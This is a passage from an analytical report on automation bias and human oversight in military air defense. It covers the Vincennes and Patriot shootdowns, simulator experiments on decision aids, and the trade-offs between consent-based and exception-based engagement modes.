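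He called the claim that Aegis worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all". He argued that a warship includes its crew, so if ship and crew together shoot down an airliner, the system has failed. He also rejected stress as an excuse, since a warship has to work in battle. In his view, Aegis had turned the captain from an expert who put the evidence together into an authority who approved what the system was ready to do.

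Rochlin supports his view of Aegis with the example of the frigate *Sides*, whose crew had simpler equipment and judged the aircraft harmless. But he goes too far when he calls the ship's circumstances "precisely the same", because *Sides* was not in a gunfight. His view would be more convincing if crews with simpler displays did better with the same tracks while under the same attack. His view of inquiries needs different evidence, such as files showing that investigators found faults in design or command but left them out of their conclusions.

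Iran's final report on Flight 752 looks like an example, if the Canadian team is right about what the report omitted. Official vocabulary can narrow attention in a similar way. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that after an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term describes the last step and leaves out how the aircraft came to look like a target. The Navy's *Gettysburg* inquiry is a counterexample, because it criticized training, equipment and the admiral's staff as well as the captain.

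Ding criticizes how the Pentagon bought Patriot's software, and he extends that criticism to the contractors behind Aegis. He counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the official *Vincennes* report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, told Ding that in the 1970s he had argued unsuccessfully for the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

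The missing indicator matters because it could have exposed the reported dive as false, whatever caused it. The TADMUS researchers later put such an arrow on their prototype. Jaffe's story comes from memory, though, and events seemed to prove him right, which is when hindsight bias is most likely. A report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, is better evidence because its auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown. They found that the Navy had tested Aegis under unrealistic conditions, in which crews could work out roughly when threats would come and from where.

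Under the demanding test Ding proposes for his own theory, the flaw should have been known, should trace back to how the software was developed, and should neither have added complexity nor have been fixable by training. The Patriot's classification problem meets the first two conditions. It is less clear that it meets the last, since better training might have taught crews to wait for the label to change.

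Ding's example of software done well is a planning tool that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked with users from the start, and when the volume of flights overloaded it, they fixed it within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this was a single mission. Scheduling errors are also much easier to correct than identification errors, because a planner who spots one can change the schedule, while a crew that has fired on the wrong aircraft usually learns of the mistake too late.

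## Laboratory experiments on identification and targeting tasks

Investigators in an inquiry have one crew, one aircraft and one sequence of events to study. Researchers using a simulator know exactly what each display showed. They can give several crews the same reports in different orders, or program a computer to give wrong advice at a chosen moment, and then count the mistakes.

Experiments on early impressions come closest to testing scenario fulfillment. Researchers can test automation bias more directly in experiments on decision aids, because they control when the aid is wrong.

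### The same reports in a different order

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which reports arrive should not matter. Each report multiplies the odds, and tripling them before dividing by three gives the same result as dividing first. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1992 that people instead adjust their current belief after each report, and that they adjust it more when it is further from what the report supports. In a simple version of their model, a report that an aircraft is hostile closes half the gap between the current belief that it is hostile and certainty, while an equally strong report that it is harmless cuts that belief in half.

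| Order of reports | Belief at the start | After the first report | After the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, then harmless | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Harmless, then hostile | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |

Both rows contain the same evidence, but the later report has more influence on the judgment. Psychologists call this a recency effect. In a primacy effect, the earlier report has more influence.

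Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, studied order effects in Patriot officers using the Army's Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss. Under certain conditions, the order in which officers received the same information changed how they identified an aircraft and what action they took against it. The effect on action is more worrying because an officer could change a stated probability by a few points without changing the decision to fire.

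Later work in the same simulators found a more complicated pattern than the model's. Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, reports that both individual officers and two-person teams reinterpreted information according to what had come before it. They kept their first impression if they could explain away the latest report, and otherwise they went with the latest report.

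In a hypothetical case, an aircraft gives a friendly transponder reply and then drifts out of its return corridor. An officer can easily attribute the drift to bad weather or battle damage, and so keeps the "friendly" label. If the aircraft instead starts jamming the battery's radar, an innocent explanation is much harder to find, and the officer will probably change the label.

On *Vincennes*, Captain Rogers heard the label "F-14" early and the report of a dive last. He could have explained away a slow climb, but an unidentified aircraft diving toward a warship has few innocent explanations. Adelman's finding therefore gives some support to General Crist's view that the final report may have been pivotal, and rather less to Admiral Crowe's view that it probably was not.

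Navy officers showed order effects too. In *Information order and outcome framing*, Perrin, Barnett and colleagues (2001) had experienced, active-duty officers judge air contacts in a simulation of a ship's defensive systems. They varied the order of the information, the officers' workload, and whether the problem described outcomes as gains or losses. Order significantly affected the officers' judgments, and workload had a small but systematic effect. Describing outcomes as gains or losses had no detectable effect, although this is one of the best-known influences on decisions in psychology. Evidently, not all biases found in students carry over to experts, so each bias needs to be tested in experts separately.

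An order effect can be reasonable. An aircraft that turns toward a ship after a radio warning is more threatening than one that turned before it, because the pilot may have heard the warning and ignored it. Perrin and colleagues thought their results looked like a judgment bias but acknowledged that officers might have been matching each sequence to a pattern they knew. To rule this out, researchers would need sequences in which the order carries no information, such as two old radar readings that reach the officer in an arbitrary order.

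### Evidence that people recognize but discount

The order experiments used few reports. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, note that even the Patriot task had only five critical pieces of evidence. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, came closer to the large volume of information analysts face in practice. They gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked them which route the enemy would probably take and how confident they were.

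Cheikes and colleagues describe a design in which the analysts worked in pairs, chose among three possible routes, and then received three rounds of 15 intelligence items. In every round, three items supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. Confidence in the first choice should have stayed about the same, but it tended to rise, whichever route the pair had chosen.

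The analysts usually recognized evidence that contradicted their first guess, but they gave it less weight than supporting evidence, often treated it as neutral, and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted it. Suspecting deception can be reasonable, because enemies do plant false evidence, but an analyst who explains every contrary report that way cannot find out that the first guess was wrong.

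A small discount adds up quickly. Suppose a pair of analysts starts with even odds between two routes, and each of the 18 informative items ought to double the odds in one direction or the other. The nine items on each side should cancel out. If the analysts let contrary items shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, they end with odds of

(2 ÷ 1.5)⁹ ≈ 13 to 1,

or 93% confidence, from evidence that favors neither route.

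The analysts could not choose which items they received. Tolcott later found that analysts who could choose paid more attention to contrary evidence than those who received the items passively. This fits Bainbridge's observation that plant operators understood a process better when they ran it by hand.

Cheikes and colleagues repeated the test with a different problem. They sent 24 employees of a research corporation 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*, in four rounds. Half had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted three possible causes: a sailor ramming the powder in too hard, static electricity, or a device planted by the gun captain. Nobody has settled the real cause, so participants could not look up the answer.

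The more confident people were in an explanation, the more strongly they rated later evidence for it. The correlation was about 0.31 across all rounds. It was 0.47 among people without analysis experience and 0.23 among those with it. Experience seems to have reduced the bias without removing it, but it was not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The correlation could also have another explanation. A participant who knows a lot about static electricity might rate that cause as plausible in the first round and the evidence for it as strong in later rounds, without either rating influencing the other. Adelman and Bresnick's experiment with officers avoids this problem because the researchers themselves varied the order.

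Cheikes and colleagues also counted complete reversals, in which a participant read evidence against an explanation as evidence for it, or vice versa. They found only 14 in 984 ratings (1.4%). Thirteen came after the first round, and 11 of those concerned the explanation the participant currently favored. That pattern looks like scenario fulfillment, but the researchers considered the numbers too small to show that people distort evidence in favor of their preferred explanation more than in favor of others.

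Scenario fulfillment in the strict sense requires a reversal, such as an operator seeing a climb and reporting a descent. Reversals were rare in this experiment and discounting was common, which makes an ordinary slip a more plausible source for the first report of a dive aboard *Vincennes*. But the participants read short passages of text by e-mail, in a session of up to two hours. A petty officer reading changing numbers off a small display during a gunfight has far more opportunity to mistake a climb for a descent.

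### What a decision aid gains and costs

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the most cited experiment on automation bias. It compared students who had a computer aid with students who did not, using a simple flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Each of the 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 such events over eight sessions, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. For half of the students, a computer announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had told these students that the computer could make both kinds of mistake, and that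 the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| No response to an event that the aid failed to announce (out of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row shows errors of omission and the second errors of commission. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

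The table shows that students with the aid did better on the task as a whole, although the published abstract says that those without it did. The abstract's claim holds only for the 12 events on which the aid failed, which can be separated from the other 88 by subtracting the third row from the fourth. On those 12 events, students with the aid gave an average of 5.64 correct responses, about 6.2 fewer than the 11.83 given by students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students who had it gave about 11.2 more correct responses than those who did not. Over all 100 events, they gave about five more.

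Each failure of the aid therefore subtracted about half a correct response, and each good prompt added about an eighth of one, so one failure canceled roughly four good prompts. The aid is worthwhile if all mistakes are equally serious. In air defense, however, firing a missile at a friendly jet is more serious than missing a reminder, so an aid that improves the total score could still be unacceptable.

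The 3% miss rate for students without the aid covers only the six unannounced events. On those, the researchers counted any response as a success, even the wrong button, because they wanted to know whether students had noticed. On the 88 ordinary events they counted only correct responses, and students without the aid scored 82%. Students working alone were considerably better at noticing an event than at responding to it correctly.

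On average, these students thought the computer was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed it. Checking the gauges was also quick, since they were on the same screen. Even at three seconds each, 100 checks would have taken five of the 67 minutes. Students who followed more wrong instructions tended to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than what had caused it.

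The results fit what Jovchevski and colleagues call the weak form of automation bias, in which people save effort by not looking. The experiment alone cannot establish that the students did not look, because nobody recorded where they were looking. A student who saw a normal gauge and pressed the button anyway would have received the same score.

### A second person at the screen

Warships and Patriot batteries have crews, so a colleague might catch what one person misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this by comparing two-person crews with people working alone, and found that the crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions just as often. According to Skitka's report, the 48 pairs and 48 individuals missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

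A second person who checked independently should have helped a great deal. If each student would follow a wrong instruction 54% of the time, both would accept it only

0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 29%

of the time. The absence of any improvement suggests that the second student either was not checking or was not speaking up.

Both explanations are plausible. The "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to solve while monitoring, and only the pilot could press the buttons. People also tend to make less effort in groups. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as they did alone. The officers around *Gettysburg*'s captain had far more training than these students, but each of them could also assume someone else was watching.

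The students had met only for the experiment, and no one had trained them to challenge each other, so the result is only weak evidence about how a practiced crew would behave. It does show that adding a person to a console is not enough to create an independent check.

### Professional pilots

Professionals did not do much better when the computer gave a false alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes airline pilots flying a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire has five indicators besides the computer's warning message. During the flight, the computer displayed a false engine fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that a message alone was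 not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These pilots knew the right rule but broke it within the hour, which is more troubling than the students' results because better instruction about the rule would not obviously have helped. However, an airliner can fly safely with an engine shut down, while a real fire can destroy the aircraft. A pilot who reacts to the message at once therefore takes a much smaller risk than an officer who fires a missile.

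Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots flying with modern computerized displays, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The researchers could be sure the cues were absent because they controlled the simulator. This finding is the closest any of these experiments comes to the false reports on *Vincennes*.

The pilots' false memories show that trained people can sincerely describe evidence that never existed, even without combat or deaths to distort their memories. Investigators who rely on a crew's account of why it fired should therefore expect some of the evidence in it to be false. The false memories do not prove that anyone misread a display at the time, because a pilot could have acted on the message alone and supplied the missing signs later, when asked for reasons.

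Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The experiment did not create their sense of accountability, so the difference may reflect a careful temperament rather than a feeling that an employer could produce.

### Facts or recommendations

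A status display shows the operator facts about an aircraft ("no transponder reply, 420 knots, descending"), while a recommendation or command display shows a conclusion drawn from them ("hostile"). In *Status or recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury compared the two in an aircraft identification task. Some volunteers received status information, some a recommendation, and some both, while a control group had no aid. The form of the aid made little difference when it was correct, but when it was wrong, performance declined least among volunteers who had only status information.

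The likely reason is that an operator with a status display still has to draw a conclusion from the facts, and may notice if a wrong one conflicts with the others. A recommendation already combines the facts, including the wrong one, so to catch the error the operator has to check the facts behind it.

Crocoll and Coury's volunteers who received both a recommendation and status information were less protected against the aid's errors than those who received status information alone. This suggests that some volunteers given both followed the recommendation without considering the status information.

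Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar pattern with 27 pilots in a simulator in which ice formed on the wings or tail. The two kinds of icing call for partly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. Accurate aids improved performance, but inaccurate ones reduced it below that of pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater when the display told pilots what to do. The agreement is encouraging because the task, participants and research group were all different.

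In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 participants used an automated aid to match friendly artillery units to enemy targets. One version of the aid organized the relevant information. Three others gave increasingly specific advice, from a ranked list of every possible pairing to a single best choice. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

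Reliable advice made decisions faster. When the 80% reliable aid was wrong, all three kinds of advice reduced accuracy more than organized information did. When the 60% reliable aid was wrong, both information and advice reduced accuracy. Status displays therefore do not always have an advantage over advice, because even an operator who reasons carefully will make mistakes if the underlying facts are often wrong.

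The results for the 80% aid illustrate an awkward property of good machines, which is that people check them less. Suppose an aid is wrong 40% of the time and operators catch 65% of its errors. They act on wrong advice in

0.40 × 0.35 = 14%

of cases. Now suppose engineers improve the aid until it is wrong only 20% of the time, and the operators, who now trust it more, catch just 30% of its errors. They act on wrong advice in

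0.20 × 0.70 = 14%

of cases. The machine has become twice as good and the result is no better. These numbers are invented, and in most real systems some of the improvement would probably survive. But an armed force cannot calculate the safety of a weapon by taking the machine's error rate and multiplying it by the share of errors that people caught when the machine was worse.

Patriot's missile symbol was effectively a recommendation, and according to Riggs, the target's speed was on a separate tab. The experiments suggest that the speed should have been shown beside the symbol from the start, though with a ghost track this might not have saved the F/A-18.

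### When people reject good advice

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, a nearby Army post. Some slides contained a soldier in camouflage, and the students had to say which ones, with help from an automated detector. Unlike the students in Skitka's simulator, who followed a machine too readily, these students often refused to follow the detector even though it was better at the task than they were.

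*The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students, who tended to rely on themselves. They said they expected more of an automated aid than of a human one, but they were more likely to neglect the automated aid's help. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so they conclude it is broken when it makes a mistake that a person would easily have avoided, but they forgive a human helper for the same mistake.

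A second paper, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), tracked changes in students' trust in the detector. They initially considered it trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had explained why it might sometimes fail. The explanation restored trust and increased reliance, even when they were unwarranted. Romeo and Conti's review found much the same with explanations of AI advice.

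Differences in how much students saw of the machine's errors probably explain much of the conflict with Skitka's results. Dzindolet's students saw the detector's errors, while Skitka's would seldom have learned of an error unless they checked the gauges. Relying on the aid also saved Skitka's students the work of watching four gauges. Once Dzindolet's students had looked at a slide and formed an opinion, deferring to the detector saved them no work.

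Dzindolet's evidence suggests that a dramatic error should swing operators from trusting a system to distrusting it, as happened in the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18. The next day, the battery held its fire against every missile symbol it saw, which would have been dangerous if any of them had been real.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) found that people deferred strongly to a robot even when they had already formed an opinion. Volunteers saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard the robot's assessment before finally choosing whether to kill. The robot disagreed at random, but volunteers changed their minds in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

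Because the volunteers made their initial decisions before the robot gave its advice, the researchers could see which decisions the advice had changed. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers were unsure of what they had seen and could not check, because the images were gone. Confident advice from a machine has the most influence under these conditions. An operator with a live radar track can look again, at least until it is time to fire.

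Infantry combat identification devices work like IFF, showing "friend" after a correct reply and "unknown" after no reply. In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants decide whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, with and without such a device. They varied how often "unknown" meant an enemy and told half of the participants that rate.

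The researchers measured each person's response bias, their general readiness to shoot or hold fire, separately from their ability to tell friend from enemy. Someone relying properly on the device should become readier to shoot at "unknown" targets when few of them are friends. People who knew the proportion of friends among these targets adjusted better than people who had to work it out. Reliance correlated with how much people said they trusted the device's feedback, but not with how reliable they believed it to be.

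That finding suggests a modest, practical use for the base rates discussed earlier. The crew that shot down the Tornado knew it had received no reply, but nobody had told it how often friendly transponders failed to reply. But such a rate describes past conditions. If a new fault spread through the fleet, as apparently happened before the *Gettysburg* shootdown, operators relying on the old rate would be confident but wrong.

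### Workload and the cost of checking

Even operators with the right information and a healthy distrust of the machine need time to act on them. *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) measured how many missiles one person could supervise. In the experiment, 42 Navy personnel redirected in-flight missiles to targets that appeared suddenly. Each participant controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also answering messages and doing other tasks.

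Performance held up at 8 and 12 missiles. At 16 it fell on three measures, and participants also understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance generally declines seriously once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. The exact figure may not apply to operators in a Patriot shelter, but it seems important that an operator may cope well with a gradually rising load and then fail after a small further increase.

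Perrin and colleagues may have found that workload had only a small effect on Navy officers because the busiest condition they tested was below the point at which people begin to drop tasks. An exercise can also give false reassurance if its designers never push the crew past that point.

The missile experiment is indirectly relevant, though it did not test whether busy operators accept more bad advice. Checking is one of the easiest tasks to drop, since nothing happens on the screen if nobody does it. Experiments that compare a machine that waits for approval with one that acts unless stopped are also relevant, because an operator under heavy load may not get to the decision in time.

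In Skitka's first experiment, the computer aid apparently did not free up time or capacity for checking. Students who had handed over part of the monitoring to the computer followed the moving target no better than the others, found the task just as difficult, and reported making just as much effort.

Researchers have since begun to study the same questions in people supervising drones. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) uses a simulated task of avoiding drone collisions to examine how the direction in which an imperfect aid tends to err affects people's trust and dependence. Air defense designers influence the direction of such errors when they decide how readily software should classify something as a missile.

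### What a simulator leaves out

Several of these experiments tested professionals, including Patriot officers, Navy officers, intelligence analysts and airline pilots. However, much of the evidence on decision aids comes from students, and most of the studies of professionals are small. Simulator experiments can establish that wrong advice causes errors, but not how often crews make those errors in combat.

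The student figures may not apply to military crews, partly because experimenters need plenty of machine failures. Skitka's computer failed 12 times in just over an hour, while a crew with a good system may go months without seeing a failure. In Rovira's results, people were worst at catching the errors of a machine they had found reliable. The student figures could therefore be too low for such a crew, but too high for the Patriot crews of 2003, who had seen false missile tracks and knew, or thought they knew, what one looked like.

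Experimenters also need plenty of targets, so a student who expects a hidden soldier in many of the slides has good reason to report one. A ship's watch team in the Persian Gulf might see hundreds of airliners and no attacker, which is close to what *Stark*'s crew experienced, so its first mistake may well be failing to respond to a real attack.

The experiments do not reproduce fear. The Navy's TADMUS program re-created short deadlines, heavy workload and ambiguous information, but did not try to frighten anyone. Fear might make an operator check a friendly jet's speed once more, or it might fix the operator's attention on the missile symbol. Both effects are plausible. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar also risks its safety by taking time to check, a risk that student participants never faced.

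Skitka's students had no commander, drills or rules of engagement. Nobody had trained them to engage early or to trust the system without question, and the researchers had warned them that the computer could be wrong. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. People can therefore make the same mistake as the Patriot crews without following Army doctrine, although obedience to that doctrine may have been enough to explain what the crews did.

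## Approving or vetoing: what different engagement modes ask of the operator

In Skitka's experiment, the computer's wrong instructions did no harm until a student pressed a button. Under management by consent, a weapon likewise fires only after an operator approves. Under management by exception, it fires unless an operator stops it in time. The two modes can use the same radar, software and crew, but they differ in whether the weapon fires when the operator does nothing.

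### The ten levels

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the usual scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea machines. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reprint it in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
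| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | Approving (consent) |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time | Vetoing before the time runs out (exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
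| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is unlike the earlier ones. Moving from level 3 to level 4, for example, gives a person more help, but moving from level 5 to level 6 means that the system acts if the person does nothing, instead of waiting for approval.

A single level of automation can also be misleading, because a weapon does several jobs. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode is at level 5 for firing, but the software has already classified the target, so the operator is approving a shot at something the machine has labeled a missile. Cummings and Mitchell similarly criticize earlier drone experiments for assigning one level to flying, navigation and the mission together.

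### Who has to act

| Weapon and setting | For a shot to happen | For no shot to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator must authorize it | Nobody has to act |
| Patriot, automatic | Nobody has to act, if a launcher is ready | An operator must halt it |
| Aegis, "Auto SM" | The crew must order it | Nobody has to act |
| Aegis, "Auto-Special" | Nobody has to act, if the track meets the preset criteria | The crew must halt it |
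| Close-in gun, automatic | Nobody has to act, once the gun is on | The crew must hold its fire or have left it off |

Patriot crews have one more chance in either mode, because they can abort a missile in flight.

According to Hawley, the contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost everything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, as Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* points out, while Patriot's radar covers lower airspace with many friendly aircraft in it. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they handled ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode at all.

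Hawley writes that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for people to take part directly, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. He objects mainly that the mode's design is nearly all or nothing, so an operator has few chances to influence an engagement without stopping it.

On an Aegis ship in "Auto-Special", people make the important decision when they set the criteria and switch the mode on, which may be hours before an attack. They have plenty of time to think, but they can't know which aircraft will meet the criteria.

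A close-in gun pushes this further. Suppose an anti-ship missile flies at 300 meters a second and the gun can hit it from 1,500 meters. The missile covers that distance in

1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 seconds,

and the gun needs some of that time to shoot. Asking for approval at that point would be pointless, and a veto is hardly more realistic. The crew really decides when it turns the gun on. *Stark*'s crew never did, so its gun stayed on standby while two missiles hit the ship. The opposite error is also possible. In 1996 the close-in gun of a Japanese destroyer, *Yūgiri*, shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. Both crew members ejected safely.

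### A fifteen-second check in ten seconds

Suppose the machine has selected 100 tracks as targets, one at a time. An operator needs 15 seconds to check whether a track is really hostile and has only 10. Assume that the operator never acts on an unfinished check, that every shot destroys its target, and that every threat left alone gets through. The default then settles every case:

| Friendly tracks among the 100 | Consent: wrongful shots | Consent: missed threats | Exception: wrongful shots | Exception: missed threats |
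|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |

If both errors are equally bad, exception is safer when fewer than half of the selected tracks are friendly, and consent is safer when more than half are. If they are not equally bad, exception is safer as long as the friendly share is below

harm of a missed threat ÷ (harm of a missed threat + harm of a wrongful shot).

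The limit varies widely with the death tolls used. The attack on *Stark* killed 37 people, and the Patriot shot at the Tornado killed two. With those figures the limit is 37 ÷ 39, so exception results in fewer deaths until about 95% of the selected tracks are friendly. If a wrongful shot would instead kill the 290 people on an airliner, the limit is 37 ÷ 327, or about 11%.

The choice between modes depends on the share of false targets among the tracks the machine has selected, which can be low even when the sky is full of airliners. In the earlier illustration for Iraq, software that misjudged one friendly sortie in 10,000 produced four false missile labels alongside nine real ones. With those numbers, exception mode does less harm unless a wrongful shot is more than 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, times as bad as a missed missile. That comparison depends on what a missed missile would hit, so a battery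 defending a crowded headquarters could reasonably choose a different mode from one alone in the desert.

With 20 seconds instead of 10, the operator finishes the check. If the check is reliable, the operator approves every real threat under consent and vetoes every friendly track under exception, so the two modes give the same result. The choice of mode therefore matters most for tracks the operator doesn't have time to check.

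The number of those tracks can jump. A crew with a minute of warning can make four 15-second checks, so if 12 tracks appear at once, eight go unchecked. The system fires on none of those eight in consent mode, where it needs the operator's approval, and on all of them in exception mode, where it fires unless the operator vetoes. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley thinks a mass missile attack calls for a high level of automation, because operators who insisted on controlling each engagement closely could be overwhelmed.

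### Experiments with drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, consent and exception in a study of twelve people supervising one, two or four simulated drones. The decision aid was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, and nobody told them which. Consent produced the best performance. The mode's effect on participants' ratings of their workload and their trust in the automation was less clear, because it depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the aid. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary of a follow-up two years later, consent no longer had an advantage.

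Cummings and Mitchell ran their own test, in which 12 people each supervised four armed drones attacking air defenses. Three participants used each of the four versions of the software. In three versions, the operator armed and fired the weapons. In the fourth, the exception version, the computer did both after displaying a box for up to 30 seconds that let the operator veto the action. Occasionally a text message canceled a target, and the researchers counted how often a drone destroyed it anyway.

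Workload made a clear difference, with participants destroying seven canceled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Participants had at most 36 opportunities for this error in the busy sessions and 24 in the quiet ones, so the error rates were at least 19% and 4%.

The effect of the mode is much less certain. The exception group destroyed more canceled targets than two of the other groups, although its members seemed to understand the current situation best, perhaps because they had less to do and more time to watch. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias. But the group with the least help from the computer also destroyed more canceled targets than those two groups, so overload may explain the errors just as well. The differences between versions were not statistically significant.

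Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe the same experiment more confidently. In their summary, they say that management by exception produced the best performance on several measures but led to more strikes on friendly targets. With three people per version, one inattentive participant could account for the additional strikes.

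Cummings and Mitchell also write that consent did worst in their experiment. The consent version they tested only suggested schedule changes, and people still did the firing. It did badly because participants became preoccupied with future busy periods and kept requesting delays. This is a useful warning about decision aids, but it has little to do with approving a shot, so it conflicts less with Ruff's first result than it seems to.

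### Pilots who approved what they had not understood

The best evidence against relying on operator approval comes from airline pilots. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent involved a conflict, either because the instruction contained incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse, but they often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure.

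Pilots were worst at spotting errors in how the automation carried out an instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach. Pilots check that the runway has changed but often don't notice that the limits are gone. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" in April 2003 apparently made a similar mistake by giving an order that did more than he intended.

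Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers. In the same simulator study, pilots whose system loaded instructions automatically were less likely to notice that an instruction to descend gave an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed, some assumed the autopilot was faulty and began troubleshooting it.

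Olson and Sarter's experiment had no management-by-exception group, so it cannot show that vetoing works better. It does show that trained professionals can fail to use their power to withhold approval. The pilots would probably have missed the same conflicts under management by exception, since they could not object to something they had not noticed.

The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward exception when they imagined heavy workload, severe time pressure or a less critical task. These considerations conflict in air defense, where an attack brings heavy workload and time pressure but the task is highly critical.

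### When approval becomes routine

A frightened crew without time to check a track may approve the engagement anyway, though people who defend consent often assume that the operator will withhold approval. Suppose 31 of 100 selected tracks are friendly, and operators who can't finish their checks approve 80% of the tracks without being able to tell friend from threat. They fire on about 25 friendly aircraft and let about 14 threats through. Under exception, with no vetoes, the system would have fired on all 31 friendly aircraft and missed no threats. Requiring approval therefore spares about six friendly aircraft but lets about 14 more threats through.

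The defense analyst Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that keeping an inattentive person in the loop gives only "the illusion of human judgment". That describes routine approval well, but consent can also fail when the operator is attentive. On *Vincennes*, Captain Rogers was paying attention, and he had to turn a key before the missiles could launch. He held his fire at 20 miles, then approved the shot based on a false report from his crew, which the consent requirement could not correct.

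Vetoes have the opposite weakness, because the operator has to notice a problem and act before a deadline, often after hours in which the machine needed no correction. Problems are easier to notice when the fault is visible. In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances*, people watched a drone fly itself and could order an emergency landing. Their decisions to land it depended on how strongly the researchers disturbed its flight. A wobbling drone is visibly in trouble, but a friendly jet marked with a missile symbol may look like any other target, so the operator has to look for the contrary evidence.

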